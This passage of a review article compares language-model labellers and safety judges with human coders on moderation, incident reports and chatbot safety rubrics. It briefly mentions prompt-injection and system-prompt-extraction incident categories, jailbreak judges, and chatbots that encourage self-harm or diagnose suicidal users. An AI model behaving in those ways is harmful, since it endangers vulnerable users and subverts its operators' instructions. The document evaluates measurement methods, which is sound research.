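| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | $25 |
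| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 | $459 |

The best models fell behind the reviewers mainly because of false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of 0.98, slightly above the reviewers' 0.97, but its precision was 0.84 against their 0.98. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 150 of the 677 videos outside the category in question, and the reviewers would wrongly flag about 16. Counting any "yes" as a match probably contributed to the false alarms. GPT-4o instead missed more than a third of the relevant videos on death, injury and conflict.

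Only about a third of the videos were in English, and the rest included many in Arabic, Spanish and Japanese. Levi and colleagues report that the models generally did worse outside English. For example, all six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco. Levi and colleagues don't give scores by language for either the models or the reviewers, so it is unclear how much of the gap between them comes from language.

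The reviewers' F1 of 0.98 is probably too high, since the reference labels came from the same kind of reviewer. A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions and corrected the mistakes, and the score reflects how often that colleague disagreed. Checking an existing label is more lenient than coding the video afresh, and the models' labels were not scored this way. One reviewer failed to classify a video about a fictional serial killer under death and injury, while all six models did. The senior colleague caught that mistake, but similar mistakes in unchecked videos would lower the models' scores.

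The study also tested only models from 2024 and early 2025. Its cost figures are still useful as a rough guide, but the seven-point gap in F1 applies to models of that generation.

### Pinterest's trained reviewers

Pinterest uses language models to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) checks the labels by comparing newer models with outsourced reviewers trained by Pinterest. The reference labels came from Pinterest's policy experts, which avoids the main weakness of the Zefr study. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses such expert labels to judge both people and models.

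Dobi and colleagues report results for two policy areas, which they call A and B. Each result is the difference, in percentage points, from a single trained reviewer's score. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a coder flags, so a negative difference in this rate is an improvement.

| Coder | F1 (A / B) | Recall (A / B) | False-positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 / +2.7 | +3.3 / +2.8 | −1.9 / −1.3 |
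| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 / +2.4 | +4.0 / +8.2 | +3.3 / +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.8 / −4.5 | −8.0 / −7.5 | −2.7 / −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 / −4.1 | −14.0 / −4.1 | −2.7 / +2.1 |
| Majority of the three models | −1.8 / −0.6 | −5.0 / −0.4 | −2.7 / +0.6 |

In Dobi and colleagues' figures, Gemini scored slightly higher than the reviewer on F1 in both areas, although they write that the best individual models trail the reviewer modestly. Gemini found more violations than the reviewer but raised more false alarms. No model beat the majority vote of three reviewers. The results therefore support the claim that a good model can match one trained reviewer, but not that it can match a small panel.

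The choice of model also mattered. In area A, Gemini's recall was 18 points higher than Claude's on the same items. If a platform switched models without testing the new one, its figures could change suddenly even if its users' behavior had not.

Adding policy detail had the opposite effect from the one on Bluesky. In area A, Pinterest had tuned the shorter prompt to reduce false alarms. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the complete policy document instead, its recall rose by 10 points and its false-positive rate by 5. Its F1 was then 0.2 points above the reviewer's. The effect of added detail probably depends on whether the new text mostly describes exceptions or further violations, and on how strict the shorter prompt already was.

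Pinterest doesn't name the policy areas and keeps the absolute scores confidential, so when a model matches a reviewer, both could be very accurate or both could be poor. The published comparison also lacks sample sizes and confidence intervals, so a difference of 0.2 points may be due to chance. The authors work for the company that built the system.

The only other public comparison from 2026 that involves a platform's own trained moderators covers ten comments. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) examined comments from the news site AOL that had been moderated by OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections. OpenWeb's automated system and its paid moderators reached the same decision on six of the ten and disagreed on both examples of hate speech. The system combines several signals, including Google's Perspective toxicity scores, so the result is weak evidence about language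 models. OpenWeb also supplied the data. No platform has published a large comparison with its trained moderators that gives absolute scores for each category.

### Crowdworkers and election posts

Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to recruit than trained coders, but they are a weaker standard. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election, the USE24-XD dataset. Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families labelled every post for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, and a post could have several labels or none. Using the same definitions, 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts. The workers had good records on the site, but nobody had trained them on the categories or checked them on practice items.

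The models agreed with each other far more than the workers did. Average kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.53 for satire to 0.75 for conspiracy, compared with a range of 0.16 for satire to 0.43 for conspiracy between pairs of workers. The gap looks smaller in Wang and colleagues' summary, which reports an alpha of 0.70 for models and 0.62 for workers, because it uses the combinations of models and groups of workers that agreed best.

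This doesn't show that the models were right. They had identical instructions and probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share the same misreadings, in which case six models provide little more evidence than one. For example, all six might apply "speculation" to ordinary forecasts of the result, although the prompt defined it as unverified claims circulated for political advantage.

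On some categories, the models agreed with each other more than with the workers' majority labels, which gives some reason to doubt their reliability. On speculation, the average kappa between models was 0.58, but each model's kappa with the workers' majority was only between 0.26 and 0.37. On hate speech, the models averaged 0.62 with each other and between 0.28 and 0.46 with the workers. The models evidently share a reading of some categories that differs from the workers'. Agreement with the workers was highest on conspiracy, at between 0.56 and 0.62. The published single-model figures for sensationalism and satire are identical, which is probably a copying error.

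The workers' majority may not be right either. Agreement on speculation was low (average kappa 0.21), so replacing one or two workers could have changed many of the majority labels. Conservative workers applied "hate speech" more often and "speculation" slightly less often than liberal ones, and only three of the 34 workers were Republicans. Some of the workers' disagreement therefore reflects political differences that a group of models with similar training would not reproduce.

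The models did not necessarily do better than an individual worker, even though each model's kappa with the majority was higher than the average kappa between two workers on conspiracy and speculation. A majority of three is steadier than any one person, so almost any competent coder will agree with it more than with another individual. A fairer test would compare each worker with the majority of the others, then do the same for each model. To find out which reading of "speculation" was correct, the researchers would also need trained coders working from a more precise codebook.

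## Comparisons with expert coders on incident reports

Incident reports are harder to code than social media posts. A moderator mostly judges what a post contains, but someone coding an incident has to work out what happened, whom it hurt and how badly, and whether an AI system caused the harm.

Researchers have compared models with people on reports about AI, patient care, software security and injuries at work. Most comparisons are small, and some have only one human coder. When picking a broad category, models generally agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The evidence is weaker on the severity of harm, where models have either done badly or beaten a low human baseline.

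### The MIT pilot

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the entries in the AI Incident Database, and nobody reviews the labels. To find out how good such labels are, MIT had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research code ten incidents under the tracker's five taxonomies. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains in MIT's list of AI risks, plus one more from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers coded separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels, which MIT used as the reference for evaluating eight models.

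Four of the eight models were from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two were from Google (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B), one was from OpenAI (GPT 5.2), and one was Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

| Taxonomy | What the coder decides | Results with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | A severity rating for each of ten types of harm | Several models above the human baseline |
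| EU AI Act risk level | A level from minimal to unacceptable | Four of the eight models below zero |
| Causal | Three ratings, including whether the harm was intentional | All eight models well above the human baseline |
| Domain | One of 7 types of risk | Most models close to the human baseline |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower types | Some models about one incident below the human baseline |

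The human baseline for harm severity was a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.31, so a model could score higher and still be unreliable. MIT attributes the disagreement to reviewers' different levels of experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgment. The figure is based on 100 ratings of the same ten incidents. Coders of end-of-life reports, who had short reports and detailed definitions of each severity level, reached a kappa of 0.79 on severity.

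The reviewers agreed better on risk levels under the EU AI Act, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, but the models did worst on this taxonomy. Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 all agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. Across all the models and prompts that MIT tried, 57% of the errors rated the risk too low and 43% rated it too high, so the models weren't simply too strict or too lenient.

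MIT's researchers think the models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart. One possible reason is that the Act's levels depend mainly on what a system is for, while an incident report describes what went wrong. For example, a chatbot can be involved in a death without being high-risk under the Act.

MIT then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons for their risk levels, especially where those levels differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

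MIT's result is weaker evidence than it appears, because MIT wrote and tested the prompt clarifications on the same ten incidents. Clarifications that correct known mistakes on those reports may not help with new ones. MIT also picked the best result from several combinations of model and prompt, which favours combinations that scored well by chance. With ten incidents, one changed label moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points and can move weighted kappa by more. Matching the reviewers' consensus is also easier than matching either reviewer alone.

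MIT concludes that model labels have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but ten incidents are too few to establish this. The clarifications suggest that vague instructions caused some of the errors. MIT next plans a larger validation study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the revised prompts. It also plans to relabel the whole database with the new model and prompts.

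The models also differed in how consistently they labeled the same incident over three runs. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same label 94% of the time on average across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity. With a model this inconsistent, a good score from a single run could partly be luck, and an incident's label could change if someone ran the tracker again.

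### Severity of harm in patients' complaints

A much larger test of severity ratings used letters of complaint to NHS hospitals. Bunt, Goddard and colleagues (2025), in *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the overall harm that the problems in each letter had caused the patient. Two master's graduates with five hours of training on the codebook had already coded the letters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 on the 125 letters that both coded. The researchers developed their prompts on 500 letters and tested them on another 1,000, which avoided the main weakness of the MIT pilot.

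On the test letters, GPT-4o chose the same level of harm as the human coders 34% of the time. Its best weighted kappa was 0.57. The coders' 0.86 is a different measure, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Low exact agreement with a moderate weighted kappa suggests that the model often put the letters in roughly the right order but at the wrong level.

In most of its errors, GPT-4o rated harm higher than the coders did, and it rarely chose "no harm", which they used often. Bunt and colleagues read through the disagreements and found that the model's ratings reflected how ill the patient was. It tended to give a high rating when a patient had died, even if the family's complaint was about how staff handled the death, not what caused it. The codebook counts only harm caused by the care. A hospital that used these labels to find its most dangerous wards might instead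 identify the wards that treat the sickest patients.

The researchers tried to fix this by dropping the word "harm" from the prompt and asking about the severity of "healthcare incidents" instead, but the model still overestimated. Longer prompts didn't help either. Weighted kappa was 0.57 with the shortest prompt, 0.51 with fuller definitions, and 0.49 with both fuller definitions and examples. The extra text described the severity levels in more detail, but the model mainly had trouble deciding what had caused the harm. That may be why the extra text didn't help here, although detailed rules had helped models on Bluesky posts.

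GPT-4o did better on the study's two other tasks, spotting reported speech in diaries and requests for clarification on Reddit. Bunt and colleagues suggest that a coder can see these directly in the text, while identifying harm from medical error requires an inference about cause and effect. Some of the letters also described a series of mistakes over many months without telling them in order.

The quality of the text may also have lowered the scores. The letters were scans with names and other details blacked out, and GPT-4o had filled the gaps with placeholders before rating them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may be better at separating an illness from a medical error. But the mistake would be easy to miss in a smaller study, or in one that reported only weighted kappa.

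### Matching incidents to a definition

Some projects need a model only to decide whether an incident belongs to one narrowly defined type. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for judging whether a particular harm is becoming more common. An analyst first specifies who or what is at risk (the subject) and which harm to count (the risk event). A model then reads a summary of each incident in the database and marks the subject and the risk event separately as "true", "false" or "indeterminate". An incident is a full match only if both are "true".

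The researchers tested the method on two topics, injuries involving autonomous vehicles and harm involving AI chatbots. Three people coded a sample of the vehicle incidents, and four people coded a sample of the chatbot incidents. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers treated the model as one more coder instead of creating reference labels, and calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of coders. The table gives the averages.

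| Decision | Vehicles: two people | Vehicles: model and person | Chatbots: two people | Chatbots: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Risk event | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with human coders on the full-match decision more than the coders agreed with each other. For vehicles, however, it was much worse than the coders at deciding whether the risk event had happened, with a kappa of 0.51 against their 0.80. For chatbots, it came close to the human baseline on the risk event but fell somewhat short on the subject.

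A model can do badly on one part of the coding and well on the full-match decision because many mistakes on the parts don't affect that decision. If an incident involves the wrong kind of vehicle, it isn't a full match, whatever the coder decides about injuries. "False" and "indeterminate" also have the same effect on the full-match decision. The model's instructions were to prefer "indeterminate" when in doubt, so some of its disagreements with human coders may have been between those two labels. These disagreements could still matter because the upper estimate of harm includes indeterminate cases.

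The averages come from three to six pairs of coders and a single run of the model. In one chatbot pair, the model and a person agreed perfectly, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect the person's labels may not have been independent of the model's. Without that pair, the model's average kappa for chatbots falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the human figure of 0.68. The researchers call the test a sanity check and say it is too small to show that the model and the people are equivalent.

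Besides matching incidents, the model estimates how many instances of harm each one contains. The published kappas also don't cover these estimates, which had the largest effect on the results. In a case study on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, the model found 2 full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of total harm rose from 2 instances to between 10,014 and 110,025.

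Nearly all of this increase came from two entries that didn't describe single incidents. One covered a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Mengesha and colleagues noticed the problem when they read the matches, and they based their main estimate on other data. Someone who relied on the good full-match kappa without reading the matches would have reported a very large rise in harm.

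### Several labels for one incident

Many taxonomies require more than one label per incident, and two studies of such taxonomies reached opposite results. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems that includes the type of model, the attack, the attacker's intent, the security measures in place and the resulting harm, among other things. Three of the researchers used it to tag five incidents, and their average Jaccard index was 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

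ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. Bieringer and colleagues called the results promising but advised using language models only to support human annotators.

In the other study, a model did better than the human baseline. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They took 9,705 entries from three collections, including the OECD's monitor. GPT-5-mini first extracted the responses that each article reported, such as an apology, a lawsuit or the removal of a feature. It then gave each of 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32.

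Two annotators labelled 300 of these entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The Jaccard index, pooled over all the entries, was 0.66 between the annotators, 0.76 between the model and the first annotator, and 0.81 between the model and the second. The annotators chose exactly the same labels for 27% of the entries, while the model matched the first annotator exactly on 48% and the second on 55%. Kappa was 0.76 between the annotators, 0.84 between the model and the first annotator, and 0.88 between the model and the second.

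The published counts imply that the second annotator also chose 96% of the labels the model assigned, and added about 200 that it had left out. By that annotator's standard, the model assigned few wrong labels but missed about one correct label in six. The first annotator confirmed fewer of the model's labels, about 86%.

GPT-5-mini may be better at this work than ChatGPT, but their scores of about 0.8 and 0.55 can't establish this because the two tasks were too different. Bieringer and colleagues used open-ended tags to describe whole incidents, so two coders could understand an incident in the same way and still fail to match. Popchanovska and colleagues had coders choose from a fixed list, which makes matches more likely. Bieringer and colleagues' human baseline also comes from just five incidents.

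Comparing the model with people within each study is more informative. The model scored about 0.16 below the human coders in the first study and 0.10 to 0.15 above the human annotators in the second. But trained coders would probably have scored higher than the annotators in the second study, who received the same prompt as the model. The prompt named the 32 categories and gave some general instructions, but left out the researchers' rules for telling similar categories apart.

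For example, when a company switches off a chatbot feature after complaints, those rules put the action under "System & Feature Restrictions" and the coordination of the company's response under "Incident Response & Recovery". An annotator who had seen only the names could reasonably have chosen either label or both. Agreement was especially poor on "Conflict of Interest Protections", where kappa was 0.17 between the two annotators and 0.21 between the model and the first annotator. The study therefore shows that GPT-5-mini interprets category names much as these two people did, but it doesn't test whether the model can apply a codebook as well as a trained coder.

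The annotators also worked from the model's extracted list of responses, not from the articles. For a story about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, they would have seen nine short statements, including one that YouTube had removed more than 50 channels. This makes the coding easier for everyone, but it also means the human labels can't reveal responses the model failed to extract.

Popchanovska and colleagues checked the extraction separately by having another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 statements with the original articles. The model rated 87% of the statements faithful. Most of the others left out a hedge or the source of a claim, and errors were more common for articles in languages other than English. No person coded the articles from scratch, so the accuracy of the whole process, from article to label, is still unknown.

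### Unfamiliar kinds of report

A model may label one kind of report accurately but not another. Injury coding is a clear example because government agencies already hold large collections of human-labeled reports. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics developed a system for coding the event that caused an injury, the injury's source and nature, and the part of the body affected. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, trained a small classifier for each of these fields on about 72,000 coded reports of severe injuries, then tested the classifiers on 15,439 other reports from the same collection.

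The researchers also tested the classifiers on reports of workplace deaths from a different database that was new to the classifiers. These reports had no official codes, so one researcher coded 100 of them before looking at any predictions. The researchers then compared the classifiers with four inexpensive general language models. The table includes the two general models with the best average results on these fields.

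| Field (number of codes) | Trained classifier, severe injuries | Trained classifier, deaths | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, deaths | GPT-5 mini, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event (49) | 75% | 54% | 64% | 56% |
| Source (79) | 69% | 62% | 44% | 20% |
| Nature (41) | 82% | 60% | 46% | 42% |
| Part of body (46) | 84% | 69% | 36% | 29% |
| Average | 77.6% | 61.3% | 47.5% | 36.8% |

The trained classifiers scored about 16 percentage points lower on average on deaths than on injuries. Part of the drop may come from a difference in coding, since the researcher who coded the deaths may not have followed the same habits as the agency's staff. But some of it clearly comes from the new material. Another classifier predicted that the worker had lost a limb or other body part in 39 of the 100 deaths, although the researcher had found no amputations among them.

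The general models did better on the event field than on the others, where they fell well behind the trained classifiers. Smetana and colleagues rank Gemini (62%) above the trained classifiers (57%) overall because their average includes two yes-or-no fields, for amputation and hospital treatment. Gemini scored 100% on amputation, but a model that always answered "no" would do the same on this sample. On the four fields that require a real choice, the classifiers lead by about 14 points.

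The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which had learned the coders' conventions from tens of thousands of examples, while the researchers had switched off the general models' reasoning where they could. Larger general models would probably score higher. Only one person coded the 100 reports, so the comparison also lacks a human baseline. With up to 79 codes to choose from, two trained coders might often disagree too. Still, where an agency has a large archive of coded reports, a small classifier trained on it can be cheaper and more accurate than a general model.

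Security researchers face a similar problem with technical advisories and news reports. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes an expert ranking of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. To compare this ranking with real incidents, Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three open-weight models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. Of these, 6,297 came from databases of software flaws, where engineers describe a fault and its repair. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of AI controversies that relies largely on news stories.

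On the technical advisories, the models' precision varied widely by category. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, but only 13% for weaknesses in the databases that many applications use to look up relevant text. The models confused this second category with the poisoning of training data and with more general data problems. Precision was 31% for attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions, which the models had trouble separating from attacks that override those instructions, partly because many attackers do both.

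To help estimate precision, Lambros and Wilson checked 323 of the models' labels by hand, all on technical advisories. They did not measure precision for the news reports, so their statistical correction starts from a guess centred on 50%. Some categories are especially hard to tell apart in news stories. For example, a deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that uses video to get past a safety filter. Lambros and Wilson say human reviewers also found this overlap hard to resolve.

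This gap makes one of the study's most striking results hard to interpret. Misinformation came second in the ranking based on incidents but 13th in the experts' ranking, and Lambros and Wilson attribute its high position partly to the deepfake and disinformation stories from AIAAIC. Experts may underrate misinformation, or the models may have put too many stories in that category, but there is no way to tell without human labels for the news reports. The same caution applies to collections such as the AI Incident Database, which rely mainly on news, because good precision on technical advisories is weak evidence of how well a model codes newspaper articles.

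The human labels come from one reviewer, who coded 1,200 incidents first from the text alone and then again after seeing how the three models had voted. The final labels may therefore be biased towards the models' answers, and there is no second reviewer to provide a human baseline.

The models also had trouble recognising incidents that belonged in none of the categories, such as a biased hiring tool that doesn't use a language model. The paper inconsistently reports both that the models marked 2,394 incidents as out of scope and that the classifier behind the ranking never used that label, although about 38% of the human-coded incidents were out of scope. One of the models that Lambros and Wilson later tested found about half of the out-of-scope incidents. A classifier that must put every report into a category will inflate the counts of the categories it falls back on, even if it codes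 the in-scope reports well.

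## Comparisons with human raters on safety evaluation rubrics

Researchers test a chatbot's safety by sending it hundreds or thousands of prompts and counting the harmful replies, usually with an LLM judge. In one respect this is easier than coding incident reports, because the judge can read everything the chatbot wrote. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to test chatbots in the role of a mental health counsellor. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the replies from 1 ("completely safe") to 5 ("severe harm") and explained each rating. The researchers counted every score of 2 or more as a failure and reported the share of each chatbot's conversations that failed.

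### How a judge's errors change the published rate

A judge can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how both errors enter the published figure. Applied to harm, their formula is

reported rate = (true rate × recall) + ((1 − true rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, the judge will flag 6.7% of all its replies. If 4% of another chatbot's replies are harmful, the judge will flag 8.4%, so a chatbot that is twice as bad will look only 25% worse. The judge would still flag 5% of replies from a chatbot that wrote nothing harmful. At high rates, the judge underestimates harm instead, flagging 73% of replies when 80% are harmful.

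The true rate of unsafe answers is often low. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated that four Chinese models gave unsafe answers to between 0.9% and 3.4% of 538 risky queries. The judge in the example would produce more false alarms than correct detections for all four models.

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

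To correct for the judge's errors, researchers need replies that both people and the judge have labelled. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, it takes about 200 of these to narrow the confidence interval to ten percentage points. The correction still works if harm is more or less common in the test than in the labelled sample, but not if the judge's error rates differ between the two.

The measured rate of harmful outputs can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority labels on 596 outputs from the validation set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. HarmBench's own classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would overcount harmful outputs by about 17%. Three general-purpose models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65,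 and the one with the lowest recall would report less than a tenth of the true number. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), the average share of replies rated harmful was 7.9% with Claude Sonnet as the judge and 14.2% with GLM-5, although the two judges' prompts were also worded differently.

A model judge can agree with people on nearly every reply and still produce a biased rate of harm. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of three people on 94% of 50 replies. The people counted 78% of the replies as harmful and the judge counted 72%, so all three disagreements were replies that only the people considered harmful. When errors go in both directions, they can cancel out in the overall rate even though individual labels are wrong.

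### Clinicians and replies to suicidal users

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful comparisons with experts, made to validate VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Language models played ten users with different levels of risk and openness, and three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered them, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

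Six licensed clinicians trained on the rubric, and three of them independently rated each conversation. They rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it asked about suicidal thoughts when necessary and whether it guided the user to human help. They could rate each aspect as "best practice", as falling short but unlikely to hurt anyone, or as "high potential for harm", or mark it as irrelevant to the conversation. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 items, and the most serious problem they found determined the rating. Four LLM judges used the same items and instructions.

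Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77 among the clinicians and between 0.77 and 0.82 for each model judge against the clinicians' majority rating. Bentley and colleagues also added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, which is a fairer test than comparing it with a majority, and alpha was 0.76. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

The judges were less reliable on the worst replies. A majority of the clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed in 82 of these (77%) and GPT-5.2 in 90 (85%), with the other two judges in between. Sonnet had the highest alpha but the lowest recall, so overall agreement was a poor guide to how many dangerous replies a judge would miss.

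Bentley and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with each clinician separately, which gave 1,350 pairs of ratings. In 61 pairs, GPT-4o underestimated the risk by choosing one of the two milder ratings where the clinician saw high potential for harm. It overestimated the risk in 53 pairs. The underestimates make up 4.5% of all pairs, but 19% of the 322 in which the clinician chose the most serious rating. Because the two kinds of error nearly balanced, GPT-4o chose the most serious rating about as often as the clinicians did (21.8% of the time, compared with 23.9%). These results suggest that GPT-4o is better suited to estimating how often chatbots fail than to finding every dangerous conversation.

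Despite this balance, GPT-4o and the clinicians differed consistently in some ways. In 27 of 270 ratings, clinicians found high potential for harm because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a specific condition. GPT-4o gave that reason in 1 of 90. A developer who used GPT-4o to decide what to fix could therefore overlook the diagnoses. GPT-4o was also stricter than the clinicians' majority in 10 ratings of whether the chatbot guided users to human care, and more lenient in 4.

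When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rubric makes such extreme disagreements likely because a single item, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, can move a rating from best to worst.

Even so, these clinicians seem to have agreed much better than the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, who scored replies on broad five-point scales, although the two studies used different measures. The specific items probably helped, as did the feedback the clinicians received after every 30 conversations. All of them worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and may have shared the company's habits. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less with each other and with the judge.

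### High agreement and low kappa in counselling

Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues report high agreement but low kappa for their counselling test. Two experts independently judged whether each of 100 dialogue samples was harmful, and the researchers left out any that an expert marked as neutral. The judge agreed with annotator A on 86.8% of the samples and with annotator B on 80.0%, but kappa was only 0.33 and 0.39. The published percentages imply these counts:

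| | A: harmful | A: not harmful | B: harmful | B: not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 | 63 | 14 |
| Judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Kappa is low partly because most of the samples are harmful, but the judge also often failed to identify harmless ones. It matched only 4 of annotator A's 9 "not harmful" labels and 9 of annotator B's 23. A judge that always answered "harmful" would have agreed with annotator A 90% of the time, more often than the real judge did.

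Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues describe the alignment as strong and attribute the lower precision to a modest number of false alarms at the bottom of the scale. They are probably right about the source. They count the second level of the scale as a clinically significant failure, even though it is called "minimal concern". In one example at this level, a client says that colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the counsellor gently suggests another possible explanation. An expert could reasonably consider that reply harmless. But the judge flagged 19 (59%) of the 32 samples that an expert had called harmless, which is not a modest number.

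At that false-positive rate, a chatbot that never wrote anything harmful would still fail in about 59% of conversations. In the simplest version of the test, the chatbots' published failure rates range from 53% to 87%. The full version allows several rounds and stops as soon as the judge flags a conversation, which creates more chances for false alarms. Its failure rates range from 91% to nearly 100%. The 59% figure is rough because it rests on 32 verdicts, some about the same samples, and borderline cases may be more common among these than in the whole test. Still, the published rates are too uncertain to show how often the chatbots would harm a client.

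The experts also disagreed with each other. Annotator A called 90% of the samples harmful, and annotator B called 74% harmful. Another comparison in the study covers 86 samples and seems to count a sample as harmful only if both experts did. If so, the experts disagreed on at least 16 of the 86, and the kappa between them was at most about 0.41. The judge may therefore agree with the experts almost as well as they agree with each other, but their agreement is too low to validate a judge.

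Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues then had a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the counsellors' replies again. Its judgements matched GPT-4o-mini's on between 41% and 62% of replies, depending on the chatbot. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to real differences in how the chatbots behave. Such differences could make some chatbots harder to judge, but both models judged the same replies, so at least one was often wrong. The published failure rates could have been very different with a different judge.

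### General safety rubrics

Agreement tends to be higher on general safety rubrics, where raters mostly judge whether a reply helps with something harmful. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept text, images, video and sound. Five language models voted on whether each reply was harmful, whether it was a refusal, and whether the tested model had understood the input. People decided when the vote split three to two, which happened for 11.6% of replies on the question of harm.

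Three trained annotators also labelled 500 replies. Kappa between their majority and the judges' majority was 0.82, compared with 0.84 among the annotators. However, 0.82 is the average for the three questions, and for harm alone, kappa was 0.78 and agreement was 89.6%. The annotators' 0.84 is a single figure, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on harm. As with VERA-MH, the judges also had the easier task of matching a majority, and the advantage of voting.

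Pan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements on harm to borderline severity or cultural context, and only 13% to clear errors by the judges. This reading is generous to the judges, because the researchers sorted the disagreements themselves and could excuse a mistake as a borderline case. Their analysis also covers only 39 disagreements, although 89.6% agreement on 500 replies implies 52.

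A more detailed rubric can reduce such disagreements. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) introduced DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts, each with its own rubric. A rubric has four or five safety items on average. Each item names a specific harm that a reply might cause and lists exceptions, such as a refusal or an objective discussion. For a request about inhaling the gas from whipped-cream canisters, the harms include explaining how to make the canisters and describing the sensation as pleasant without an adequate warning. Hy3, a language model, wrote the rubrics from the definitions of DiagSafe's 84 safety categories. Experts reviewed 252 of the rubrics and approved all but one.

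Three experts independently labelled 236 replies as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 97.9% of them. The experts had the definition of the relevant category but did not see the rubrics. The table shows how often three judges matched the experts' majority label under different instructions.

| Judge | Generic safety prompt | Definition of the category | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
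| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

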